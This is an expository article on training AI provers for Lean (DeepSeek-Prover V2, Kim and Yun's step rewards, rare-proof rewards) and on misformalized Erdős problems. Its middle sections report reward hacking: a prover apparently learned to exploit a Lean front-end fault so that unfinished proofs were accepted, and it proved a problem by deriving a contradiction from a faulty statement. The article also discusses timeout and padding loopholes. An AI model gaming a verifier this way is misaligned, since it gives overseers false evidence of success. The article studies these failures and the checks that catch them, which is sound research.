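theorem imo_1992_p1 (p q r : ℤ) (h₀ : 1 < p ∧ p < q ∧ q < r)
    (h₁ : (p - 1) * (q - 1) * (r - 1) ∣ p * q * r - 1) :
    Answer p q r := by
  have h₂ : p ≥ 2 := by sorry
  have h₃ : q ≥ 3 := by sorry
  have h₄ : r ≥ 4 := by sorry
  have h₅ : Answer p q r := by sorry
  sorry
```

The first three subgoals are easy inequalities, but `h₅` restates the theorem's conclusion. The skeleton leaves all the difficulty in that one subgoal, as in the earlier Goldbach example. If DeepSeek-V3 had written this skeleton while the developers were collecting data, the small prover would have had to prove the original theorem with three easy facts added. A prover that couldn't prove the theorem directly would probably have failed here too.

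The steps inside `h₅` in the finished proof would have made much more useful subgoals. There, the model introduces *k*, proves that it is at most 3, and handles the three values separately.

The plan also contains a mistake. In the case where *k* and *p* are both 3, it gives the equation (3*q* − 6)(4*r* − 8) = −47 and rules it out because the left side is at least 72. The right side should be 20, but the conclusion is still correct because 72 is also more than 20. Lean checks only the Lean code, so a mistake like this doesn't affect the reward.

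The finished proof is also very long. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread Jiang (2025) opened on Lean's Zulip forum, one reader counted about ten pages, and another joked about a passage that proves the same few facts repeatedly. AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic discourages this kind of repetition, but a reward of 1 for any accepted proof does not.

### Training on the solved parts

To teach the large model to turn a plan into a proof, Ren and colleagues picked out problems that the small prover couldn't solve whole but whose subgoals it could all prove. They joined the subgoal proofs into a full proof of each problem and paired it with DeepSeek-V3's plan. This gave them hundreds of pairs without anyone having to supply a proof.

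If any subgoal stays unproved, the proof is incomplete and the problem yields no pair. Lean can still verify the subgoals that have proofs, but the theorem depends on `sorryAx`.

The subgoals are also useful as training problems in their own right. The pipeline can write each one with or without the earlier subgoals as hypotheses. For `h₄`, the two versions are:

```lean
theorem r_bound (p q r : ℤ) (h₀ : 1 < p ∧ p < q ∧ q < r)
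    (h₁ : (p - 1) * (q - 1) * (r - 1) ∣ p * q * r - 1) :
    r ≥ 4 := by sorry

theorem r_bound_with_help (p q r : ℤ) (h₀ : 1 < p ∧ p < q ∧ q < r)
    (h₁ : (p - 1) * (q - 1) * (r - 1) ∣ p * q * r - 1)
    (h₂ : p ≥ 2) (h₃ : q ≥ 3) :
    r ≥ 4 := by sorry
```

The bound follows immediately from `h₃` because *r* is greater than *q*. Without `h₃`, the prover has to derive the bound starting from 1 < *p*.

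The prover attempts statements like these in rounds. Proofs that Lean accepts are added to the training data, and the retrained prover tries again on the problems still unsolved. In a later round, it may prove a subgoal it failed to prove earlier and so complete the proof of the theorem.

A subgoal may also be false. Suppose the skeleton had claimed that *p* is at least 3, which rules out the solution (2, 4, 8). The prover could still use this claim to prove later subgoals, and Lean would accept those proofs because they only show what follows if *p* is at least 3. The results would be correct lemmas and valid training examples, but this skeleton could never become a proof of the theorem.

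The developers used the 244 validation problems of miniF2F for this training. DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of them. Ren and colleagues give no figure for the small prover alone on the same problems, so it isn't clear how much splitting the theorems into subgoals helped.

### Reinforcement learning on whole proofs

The final model has 671 billion parameters. The developers trained it first on the pairs of plans and proofs, along with proofs from the earlier rounds, and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each iteration, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof was rewarded according to whether Lean accepted it. The developers used only problems that the model could already solve at least some of the time, since it learns nothing from 32 failed proofs of the same problem.

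Subgoals therefore help mainly before reinforcement learning starts, by producing successes on problems that would otherwise yield none. During reinforcement learning, a failed proof gets no credit for its correct lemmas.

Proofs often didn't follow the model's own plan, so early in training the developers added one other reward, which penalized proofs that left out any of the planned lemmas. This teaches the model to follow its plan, whether or not the plan is good. Ren and colleagues report that it improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but not by how much. Kim and Yun later tried rewarding single tactics, which this reward doesn't do.

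### How much the plan helped

The finished model can write a plan before the proof or go straight to the Lean code. Ren and colleagues tested both modes on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, which they had kept out of training:

| Attempts per problem | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 73.8% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% | 78.3% |

The 88.9% figure is the share of problems for which at least one of 8,192 attempts succeeded. Lean automatically finds the one good proof among thousands of bad ones, which a person would otherwise have to do. This would work just as well for an unsolved problem, provided that one of the attempts is correct.

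An attempt with a plan is about nine times as long as one without, so equal numbers of attempts don't use equal amounts of computing. But 1,024 attempts with a plan produce only about a tenth more text than 8,192 without one, and they solve 86.6% of the problems instead of 78.3%, so the plan seems to be worth the extra length.

Ren and colleagues also compared formal proof with ordinary reasoning on 15 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students whose questions have numerical answers. The prover solved 6 in Lean, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 8 in ordinary language. The developers concluded that the gap between formal and ordinary reasoning was narrowing.

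The comparison is loose. The prover was given the correct answers and had 512 attempts per problem to prove them, while DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answers and was scored by a majority vote over 16 responses. But every step of the prover's proofs had to be correct, whereas DeepSeek-V3 needed only the right number. The developers had also left out geometry, combinatorics and counting problems, which can be awkward to state in Lean.

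### Proofs that Lean had never checked

PutnamBench is a collection of 658 Putnam competition problems stated in Lean. The large model solved 49 of them, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A 7-billion-parameter version of the same prover solved 13 that the large model had missed. Ren and colleagues presented this as an unexpected skill, because the small model kept using a technique that the large one didn't, and they printed two of the small model's proofs in an appendix.

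Within a day, readers began to doubt those two proofs. In Jiang's discussion, one person said that the difficult steps seemed to have no proof, and another said that the proofs didn't use most of the assumptions. Others ran the proofs through different checking software, which reported that they were incomplete. A search of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs found another of the same kind among the validation problems.

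Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarized the cause. DeepSeek was using Lean 4.9.0, an older version with a fault in its front end, the part of Lean that processes what users type and displays errors. A certain combination of commands left a goal unfinished and hid the warning that should have followed. Lean then failed to record the theorem, so the kernel never checked it. A former DeepSeek researcher said in Jiang's discussion that version 1.5 had judged proofs by the messages Lean displayed, and that version 2 probably did the same, which would explain why it accepted a proof that produced no warning.

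The kernel hadn't accepted anything false, and newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault. But according to Rute, several common checks would have missed it. Compiling the files would not have revealed it, and neither would lean4checker, which replays finished proofs through the kernel, because there was no finished proof to replay. The command `#print axioms` would have caught it by reporting that the theorem did not exist, rather than by listing `sorryAx`. SafeVerify, which compares a submission with the list of theorems it is supposed to prove, can also detect a missing theorem. It rejected the bad miniF2F proof and passed all the other published ones.

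### Learning to exploit the checker

If the checker accepts a bogus proof, reinforcement learning rewards it like a real one, so a model can learn to produce bogus proofs without any concept of cheating. One participant in Rute's discussion expected every model trained this way to do so.

In Jiang's discussion, Thomas Zhu, who did much of the testing, at first suspected a coincidence rather than an effect of training. He changed his mind when he found that the small model's unusual technique helped trigger the fault, so the supposed skill was at least partly a way around the checker. The trick could have "solved" almost any problem, so it is odd that only one of the 439 published miniF2F proofs relied on it.

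The arithmetic of GRPO suggests a possible reason. Suppose that Lean seems to accept 16 of 32 attempts at a problem, and one of the 16 is bogus. The bogus proof gets an advantage of 1, the same as the 15 valid ones, so training doesn't favor it over them. If the bogus proof is the only one that passes, its advantage is about 5.6. Exploiting a fault in the checker therefore gets the largest advantage on problems that the model can't otherwise solve. DeepSeek had mostly excluded those from its reinforcement learning, but unsolved problems are of this kind, and a bogus proof may be the only attempt that gets any reward.

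For this reason, the participant in Rute's discussion advised developers to use the safest available check during training, even if it is slower. Checking only the published proofs would be too late, because the model would already have learned the trick.

The developers revised their paper in July 2025 and acknowledged that the small model had used the fault on several PutnamBench problems. They wrote that the large model did not do this, but they also withdrew the bad miniF2F proof and lowered one of the large model's validation scores by one problem. As a participant in Jiang's discussion pointed out, this suggests that the large model had written that proof.

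### Why 49 became 47

The incident cast doubt on all the Putnam results. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, who passed on suspicions that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". The suspicions turned out to be wrong about the 49 proofs in the official count. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, ran them through SafeVerify and reported in Jiang's discussion in June 2025 that all had passed.

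He also read the proofs alongside the original problems and found that 2 of the 49 formal statements contained small errors that made them much easier. He sent DeepSeek the corrected versions, and the count fell to 47 of 657. The drop came from these errors, not from the fault in Lean. Both proofs were valid for the misstated problems, so it took a person comparing the statements to notice the errors.

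The miniF2F score has a similar flaw. A user on Lean Zulip (2025) reported that version 2 had proved a test problem by deriving a contradiction from the problem's faulty formal statement. One problem changes the score by only 0.4 percentage points, but the user suspected that the model might have learned to recognize and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning, where proving a contradictory statement earns the same reward as proving a meaningful one.

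### Open provers since then

DeepSeek released version 2 openly, and other open models soon overtook it. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's, that solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts each, which put it first among open models at the time. On miniF2F, it solved 88.1% of the problems with 32 attempts, almost as many as DeepSeek's model had solved with 8,192. When it could also correct its proofs using Lean's error messages, much as DeepSeek's version 1.5 had done, the figure rose to 90.4%. Like DeepSeek, its developers created more training problems when progress stalled, using synthetic ones of increasing difficulty.

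Even so, 86 problems is now a low score on PutnamBench. Logical Intelligence says that its *Aleph prover* had solved 637 of 672 problems by December 2025, up from a previous best of 462 of 660. It also reports that the latest 137 took an average of about five hours and $54 each, with about 17 lemmas per proof.

With the score at almost 95%, the remaining failures may reflect flaws in the benchmark as much as limits of the provers, because some of the problems that no prover has solved may be false as stated. Joseph Myers, one of the two mathematicians who marked AlphaProof's olympiad proofs, warned in Jiang's discussion that errors in formal statements matter more as scores rise.

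## Rewarding single Lean steps during training

In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, a failed proof earned 0 whether it contained one bad tactic or twenty. But Lean's error messages show where a proof went wrong, and Kim and Yun of KAIST in South Korea use them to give every tactic its own reward during training. Their method needs no human step labels or second model to grade the tactics, and it gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt at a problem fails.

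### From error messages to scores

Lean parses a proof into a syntax tree that gives each tactic's position in the text. As it runs the tactics, Lean records the goals at each point and any errors. Kim and Yun sort the tactics by starting position, which puts them in the order the model wrote them.

Lean usually stops running a block of tactics when one fails. The remaining tactics produce no error messages, so they would count as verified without a special rule. Kim and Yun therefore count every tactic from the first error onwards as failed, a rule they call first-error propagation. They reason that a language model writes from left to right, so whatever follows the error continues a proof that is already broken.

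If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. If it rejects the proof and the first error is in tactic *j*, the score of tactic *k* is

$$\varphi(T_k)=\begin{cases} d_1 & \text{if } k<j,\\ d_2 & \text{if } k\ge j.\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments *d*₁ is −0.05 and *d*₂ is −0.1. Here are the scores for a failed version of the earlier proof about even numbers:

| Tactic | What happens in Lean | Score |
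|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1` | runs | −0.05 |
| `obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2` | runs | −0.05 |
| `exists w1 + w2` | runs | −0.05 |
| `exact hw1` | type error | −0.1 |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | never runs | −0.1 |

The last line gets the larger penalty even though it would have been valid in place of `exact hw1`. The rule is even harsher on proofs with independent parts. If a model tries to prove that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* by proving divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately, an error in the first part makes the rule mark a correct proof of the second as failed.

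Training then combines two advantages. The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO one, the same for every token of the attempt. The process advantage belongs to a single tactic. It is the tactic's score minus the group's average outcome reward:

$$A_{\text{process}}=\varphi(T_k)-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

Kim and Yun add the reward for a tactic only to its first token, which is usually part of the tactic's name. Choosing between `rw` and `exists` largely determines how the proof continues, so they want that choice to get the credit. Sometimes the wrong token gets the credit or penalty. In `exact hw1`, the mistake is `hw1`, but `exact` gets the penalty. Similarly, `exists 6` and `exists 7` have the same first token, although only one of them works.

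### Two groups of eight attempts

The effect depends on whether any attempt in the group succeeds. Kim and Yun sample four attempts per problem, but groups of eight allow comparison with the earlier GRPO example.

| | All eight fail | One of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome reward | 0 | 0.125 |
| Outcome advantage, accepted proof | – | 2.65 |
| Outcome advantage, failed proof | 0 | −0.38 |
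| Process advantage, accepted proof | – | 0.875 |
| Process advantage, before the first error | −0.05 | −0.175 |
| Process advantage, from the first error on | −0.1 | −0.225 |

In the group with one success, the first token of each tactic in the accepted proof gets a total of 2.65 + 0.875, or about 3.52. In a failed proof, the totals are about −0.55 before the error and −0.60 from the error on. The accepted proof dominates the update, and the difference between sound and faulty steps in failed proofs has little effect.

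When all eight attempts fail, the outcome advantage is zero and only *d*₁ or *d*₂ remains. A faulty step then gets twice the penalty of a sound one. Step rewards could make the most difference here, because every group for an unsolved problem consists entirely of failures until some attempt succeeds. Such groups are also common on hard but solvable problems. If a model proves a theorem once in ten attempts, about 43% of its groups of eight and about 66% of its groups of four contain no success.

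Both scores are penalties, so a sound step in a failed proof is still penalised, but less than a step that Lean rejects. Suppose that five of the eight attempts open with a tactic that Lean accepts and three with one that it rejects. Training pushes against all eight openings, but twice as hard against the three rejected ones, and over many such groups probability shifts towards the openings that Lean accepts. The model can learn from such a group only which tactics run without an error at a given goal, because the scores don't depend on whether a tactic leads towards a proof.

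### What the step rewards added

The main experiments started from STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover that Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma had trained by having it invent conjectures and try to prove them. Kim and Yun trained it further on 10,000 examples drawn at random from its own dataset of 3.26 million proofs. The training took less than a day on four graphics processors, and the step rewards added almost no computation, because outcome-only training also has to run Lean on every proof. The model wrote Lean code without any reasoning in ordinary language.

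They tested the result on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of theorems from undergraduate textbooks. The table gives the share of problems solved with 64 attempts each, for the full method and for variants of it:

| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean before further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Step reward only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both rewards (the full method) | 59.2% | 19.0% |
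| Both, without first-error propagation | 58.2% | 18.3% |
| Both, without subtracting the group average | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Both, with *d*₁ = *d*₂ = −0.1 | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| Both, with *d*₂ = −0.5 | 59.2% | 18.6% |
| Both, step reward on every token of a tactic | 57.8% | 18.1% |
| Both, step reward on the last token | 57.5% | 17.7% |
| Both, first token plus the most uncertain 10% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
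| Both, with credit for later steps as well | 57.5% | 18.6% |

The gain of 2.5 percentage points on miniF2F is about six problems. Outcome-only training accounts for roughly half of it, so the step rewards add about three problems. On ProofNet, training didn't improve results with 64 attempts. With 32 attempts, the full method raised the share of theorems solved from 17.2% to 18.6%, so it seems to have helped the model prove theorems in fewer attempts rather than prove new ones. On a second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the full method's advantage over outcome-only training was similarly small, at 0.4 points on miniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet.

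Five of the eight variants that combine both rewards did worse on miniF2F than the outcome reward alone, so the benefit depends on getting several details right together. These comparisons all use the test problems, so the best combination may have scored highest partly by chance. Kim and Yun describe the method as robust to different values of *d*₁ and *d*₂ on miniF2F, but they list as a limitation that the fixed scores are "somewhat sensitive across different models and datasets".

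The row for the step reward alone comes closest to training on an unsolved problem, where the outcome reward contributes nothing. It is still a slightly easier case, because tactics in accepted proofs scored 1. The model gained almost nothing on miniF2F and got worse on ProofNet. Kim and Yun say that such training converges too early because it lacks a global objective. They do not report how much the model learned from groups in which every attempt failed, and all their training problems came from a dataset of theorems with proofs.

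Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, also tried to build a more detailed reward from Lean's feedback, but they got no favorable results and kept a simple reward for success or failure. Letting the model read Lean's error messages did help. Unlike a score of −0.1, these messages can identify a wrong lemma name or type. The 7-billion-parameter prover writes a proof, sees Lean's response and revises the proof within the same attempt. This raised the miniF2F score at 32 attempts from 63.1% for the starting model, a version of Kimina-Prover, to 68.4%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 65.5%.

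Ji and colleagues trained only on theorems that the model proved in one to four of eight attempts. When they started from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which already solved 75.6%, they found fewer than half as many theorems in this range and gained only one point.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun print a failure of their own model that shows what the scores miss. The first problem of the 2019 olympiad concerns functions *f* from integers to integers that satisfy

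$$f(2a)+2f(b)=f(f(a+b))\quad\text{for all } a, b,$$

and the task is to show that *f* is either zero everywhere or of the form *f*(*z*) = 2*z* + *c*. The model substituted every pair of values from 0, 1 and 2 for *a* and *b*, which gave it nine equations. It simplified these and then called `omega`, a tactic that solves problems in linear arithmetic with integers.

Lean reported the first error at `omega`, so that step got the larger penalty. The substitutions got the smaller one because each is valid. But nine equations about particular numbers cannot determine *f* on all the integers. A productive start keeps *b* arbitrary. Setting *a* = 0 and replacing *b* by *b* + 1 gives one expression for *f*(*f*(*b* + 1)), and setting *a* = 1 gives another. Comparing them shows that *f* rises by the same amount at every step. If the model had written these two substitutions and then made a syntax error,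 they would have scored −0.05 each, the same as the useless ones.

Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, even a useless one, so a model that alternates `revert` and `intro` a few times before finishing gets the full step reward each time. Average proof length stayed stable in the experiments, so padding did not become widespread, but the scoring does not discourage it.

Time limits create another problem. Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds and give attempts that time out 0 on both rewards. When all attempts fail, 0 is the best available score, since even a valid tactic gets −0.05. On an unsolved problem, a model could therefore avoid every penalty by writing proofs that take too long to check. No one has reported this happening. In these experiments, the 15-second limit gave the best overall results. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30 seconds, which Kim and Yun attribute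 to a preference for shorter proofs.

The obvious repair is to reward progress as well as validity, and the number of open goals is easy to count. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, tried this with ReProver, a model that proposes one tactic at a time. They took goals from human proofs, had the model suggest eight tactics for each, and ran every suggestion in Lean. GRPO then compared the tactics with one another, so no proof had to be finished. An invalid tactic got 0, and a valid one got

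$$R=2\ln\left(1+e^{(\text{goals before}\,-\,\text{goals after})/2}\right).$$

Under this formula, a tactic that closes a goal gets about 1.95, and one that leaves the number of goals unchanged gets 1.39. Splitting a goal into two, as a proof by induction does, gets only 0.95. So a `revert` that makes no progress gets a higher reward than the first step of an induction, even if induction is the only way to prove the theorem. The formula also can't distinguish a tactic that makes a goal false from one that makes no progress if both leave the same number of goals, as `exists 6` does in the earlier example.

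Even so, the share of valid tactics among the model's suggestions rose from 40.8% to 51.0%, while the share of test theorems it proved rose only from 52.76% to 53.21%. When Rajaee and colleagues instead trained the model on pairs of one valid and one invalid tactic, with no credit for closing goals, it produced more valid tactics than before but proved fewer theorems, about 50.9%. They suspect that tactic length happened to correlate with validity in the training pairs, which pushed the model towards long tactics that weren't necessarily useful.

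### The argument from reward shaping

Kim and Yun defend the form of their scores with an idea from reinforcement learning called potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

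Here γ is a discount factor, which can be 1 for a proof of limited length. The intermediate potentials then cancel, and the additions sum to the difference between the final and initial potentials. A detour that returns to the same state gains no reward from the additions, so they cannot make a bad strategy look better than a good one. Ng and his coauthors proved that, under suitable conditions, the best policies stay the same.

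The ideal potential for a proof would be *V*(*s*), the probability that the model completes a valid proof from where it stands. Kim and Yun assume that a proof can't recover from an error, and write *q*(*s*) for the probability that the next tactic has none. It follows, they argue, that

$$V(s_{t+1})=\frac{V(s_t)}{q(s_t)}$$

after a valid tactic, while *V* falls to 0 after an error. Each valid tactic would then raise the chance of success or leave it unchanged, so it would be right to treat valid steps better than faulty ones.

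The equation holds on average over the valid tactics, but it need not hold for any one of them. Suppose the goal is to find an *n* with *n* × *n* = 49, and a model writes `exists 7` 50% of the time, `exists 6` 30% of the time and something invalid the other 20%. Its chance of success is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 after any valid tactic. The actual chance is 1 after `exists 7` and 0 after `exists 6`. The argument leaves out the difference between a productive step and a dead end, which is what the objection is about.

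The actual scores also don't come from a single potential. Kim and Yun construct a separate potential for each attempt by working backwards from the end, which is possible for any list of numbers. An accepted proof with five tactics has a total score of 5, so the starting state gets a potential of −5. The failed proof about even numbers has a total of −0.35, so the same starting state gets 0.35. The 1999 result doesn't apply here because it requires one fixed potential per state. Kim and Yun claim no guarantee of optimality and present the argument as an interpretation of their design.

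Approximating *V* more closely would require a model trained to estimate it. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) say in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* that scaling up Lean provers requires learned process reward models of this kind. Kim and Yun did not compare their method with one because they knew of no large set of step labels for Lean. A learned score could distinguish `exists 7` from `exists 6`, but it would be an estimate that Lean could not certify.

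### Rewarding rare proofs instead

Another approach leaves Lean's reward at 1 or 0 and changes which successes count most. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with ordinary GRPO. The trained model did better than the original when given up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when given hundreds. GRPO had mostly reinforced correct proofs that the model already wrote often, and almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones.

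Rare proofs matter most when the model gets many attempts at each theorem. If a model proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of proving it at least once in 512 attempts. Making its correct proofs 20% more likely raises that chance to 70%. The same increase makes no visible difference for a theorem that the model proves half the time, because 512 attempts will almost certainly include a proof anyway.

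To counter the bias, He and colleagues rank the *G* attempts in a group by how probable the model considers them, with rank 0 for the most probable, and reduce the reward for common proofs:

$$r_i=R_i\left(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right).$$

*R*ᵢ is Lean's verdict, so a failed proof still gets a reward of 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, and they are the most and least probable in the group, plain GRPO gives both an advantage of 1.73. The new rewards are 0.75 for the most probable proof and about 0.97 for the least probable, which changes their advantages to about 1.42 and 2.00.

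They also made two training passes over each batch of attempts. GRPO limits how far it moves the probability of any attempt in one batch. Common proofs tend to reach that limit first, so the second pass mainly affects the rare ones. With both changes, the model proved 8,065 of the 9,600 training theorems the first time each came up in training, with 32 attempts per theorem. A model trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, and the untrained model proved 7,707. A model from a larger run performed about as well as DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned version. It was slightly behind on miniF2F and, with 128 attempts, slightly ahead on theorems held out from the training set.

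The change makes no difference to a group with a single success, because GRPO rescales the rewards and cancels the reduction. A group with no success still gives no training signal, so He and colleagues took their training theorems mainly from a set that an earlier search, using a great deal of compute, had shown to be solvable. On an open problem, their method could help only before the first success, by widening the range of proofs the model tries.

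## Erdős problems: correct proofs of misstated problems

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so a model can write a correct proof of a statement that differs from the problem people meant. This seems to have happened in late 2025 with a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online catalogue of more than 1,200 problems that Erdős and his collaborators left open.

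### How a statement goes wrong

A Lean function has to return a value for every input of its type, so the library supplies values where ordinary mathematics has none. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, which makes 0 − 1 equal to 0, and division by zero returns zero. Lean accepts all three of these theorems:

```lean
theorem sub_fails : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n - 1 + 1 = n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)

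theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩

theorem impossible (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) :
    1 = 2 := by omega
```

The first refutes a familiar identity, which fails at *n* = 0 because the left side is 1. The second proves that some fraction has the reciprocal 0, although in ordinary mathematics none does. The third derives 1 = 2 from the hypotheses *n* < 3 and *n* > 5. No number satisfies both, so the theorem is valid but never applies. Contradictory hypotheses are harder to spot when they are stated separately from the theorem. Rute (2025) warns in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that a few inconsistent variables declared before a theorem can make a worthless proof look believable.

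Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is a public collection of research problems stated in Lean, and it has become the main place to watch such errors turn up. It opened in May 2025 and has grown to 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. Almost half of all the statements come from Bloom's catalogue. The paper *Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts the 291 misformalizations that contributors have corrected:

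| Source of the error | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Lean reads the notation differently, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| Lean's types or operations behave in a way the translator overlooked | 103 |
| The translator drops a hypothesis or gets a quantifier or connective wrong | 140 |
| The original text leaves a convention unstated | 23 |
| The problem changed as people repeated it in print | 15 |
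| The original text contains a mathematical mistake | 1 |

One faulty definition in the second group concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Another concerned groups of polynomial growth, in which the number of elements reachable in *n* steps is at most *C* × *nᵈ* for some constants *C* and *d*. The definition included *n* = 0, where one element is reachable but the bound is 0 unless *d* is 0, so it would have excluded every infinite group.

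In a problem from one of his lists, the mathematician Ben Green asks about two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 elements. He asks whether some member of one set plus some member of the other must be composite. Green meant this for large *N*, a convention he left unstated. The first Lean version covered every *N*, which made it false, because when *N* = 1 both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, a prime.

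Translators made 252 of the 291 errors. The other 39 came from mistakes or omissions in the original text, so a Lean expert who translated it faithfully would have reproduced them.

### How many statements are unfaithful

Nobody knows how many mistakes remain after the 291 corrections, so that count doesn't give an error rate. *Formal Conjectures* describes an audit that gives a better indication. It covered 100 statements drawn at random from those not marked as open, and combined corrections already made in the collection with checks by people and language models. It found 14 unfaithful statements, which the paper treats as a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the original claim.

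Half of this sample was tests, textbook results and basic facts about definitions, so the rate for research problems could well differ. Humans had also reviewed these statements, whereas AlphaProof's translator, without a reviewer, got only 60% of its test problems right on the first attempt. The two faulty statements among DeepSeek's 49 Putnam solutions don't show the overall rate either, because George Tsoukalas was checking only solved problems, and statements that are too easy are more likely to be solved.

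### Problem 124

Choose a few whole numbers *d*₁ < *d*₂ < … < *dᵣ*, each at least 3, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\frac{1}{d_2-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list the powers of each number and add some of them together, using each entry at most once. Problem 124 asks whether every sufficiently large integer is such a sum. The answer may depend on where the lists of powers start, and Erdős posed the problem in two ways. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives both in Lean:

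| | Easier version (1997) | Harder version (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of each *d* | 1, *d*, *d*², … | *dᵏ*, *dᵏ*⁺¹, …, for any fixed *k* ≥ 1 |
| Extra condition | none | the numbers *dᵢ* have no common factor |
| List for 3, 4 and 7 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, … | 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, … when *k* = 1 |
| Credited solver, May 2026 | Boris Alexeev, using Aristotle | none |

The company Harmonic makes Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs. In November 2025 Alexeev applied it to the problem, and it proved the easier version. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known result.

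Brown's criterion concerns a list of whole numbers in increasing order, starting with 1. If each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive integer is a sum of entries from the list. To apply it here, let *x* be the next power on the list. The powers of *d* that come before it are 1, *d*, …, *dᵐ*, where the following power *dᵐ*⁺¹ is at least *x*. Their sum is

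$$1+d+\dots+d^m=\frac{d^{m+1}-1}{d-1}\ge\frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

Summing this over all *dᵢ* gives at least (*x* − 1) times the sum of 1/(*dᵢ* − 1), which is at least *x* − 1. The criterion therefore holds, so every positive integer is a sum of the required kind. In the harder version with *k* = 1, this argument fails because the list contains no 1 and each *dᵢ* contributes 1 less.

Nguyễn (2025) opened a thread about the proof, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on Lean's Zulip forum on 30 November 2025. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked that, "before everyone goes crazy", somebody who knew the Erdős problems confirm the statement and check that the literature didn't already contain a solution. About three hours after the thread opened, Bloom wrote that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked exactly this question in two problem collections published in 1997. But he added that Erdős had posed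 the harder version in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li, and that Aristotle's proof did not appear to resolve it.

The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but this was harmless because Aristotle's proof never used it. The important difference was between two of Erdős's own texts.

Bloom still credited Aristotle with a correct proof of a question Erdős had actually published. He considered the question about as hard as a competition problem, and wouldn't have been surprised if it had appeared in a competition, and perhaps in the training data. He gave little weight to the nearly 30 years the problem had been open, because he doubted that anyone had seriously tried it. He hadn't tried it himself before adding it to his catalogue.

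It isn't certain that Erdős misstated the problem. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant to pose the harder version again in the two later collections but written it down wrongly. Bloom also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant to ask both questions, one of which was easy.

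### Proofs that answered the intended question

Problem 728 had a similar flaw. For given positive constants ε and *C*, it asked for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* larger than ε*n*, such that

$$a!\,b!\ \text{ divides }\ n!\,(a+b-n)!\quad\text{and}\quad a+b>n+C\log n.$$

When ε is less than 1, *a* = *b* = *n* works for any large *n*, because both factorial products are then *n*! × *n*!. The corrected Lean statement considers only small ε and adds the condition *a* + *b* < *n* + *C*′ log *n*, for every *C*′ greater than *C*. This condition rules out the trivial solution. With *C*′ = 2, for example, *a* = *b* = *n* would require *n* < 2 log *n*, which no whole number satisfies.

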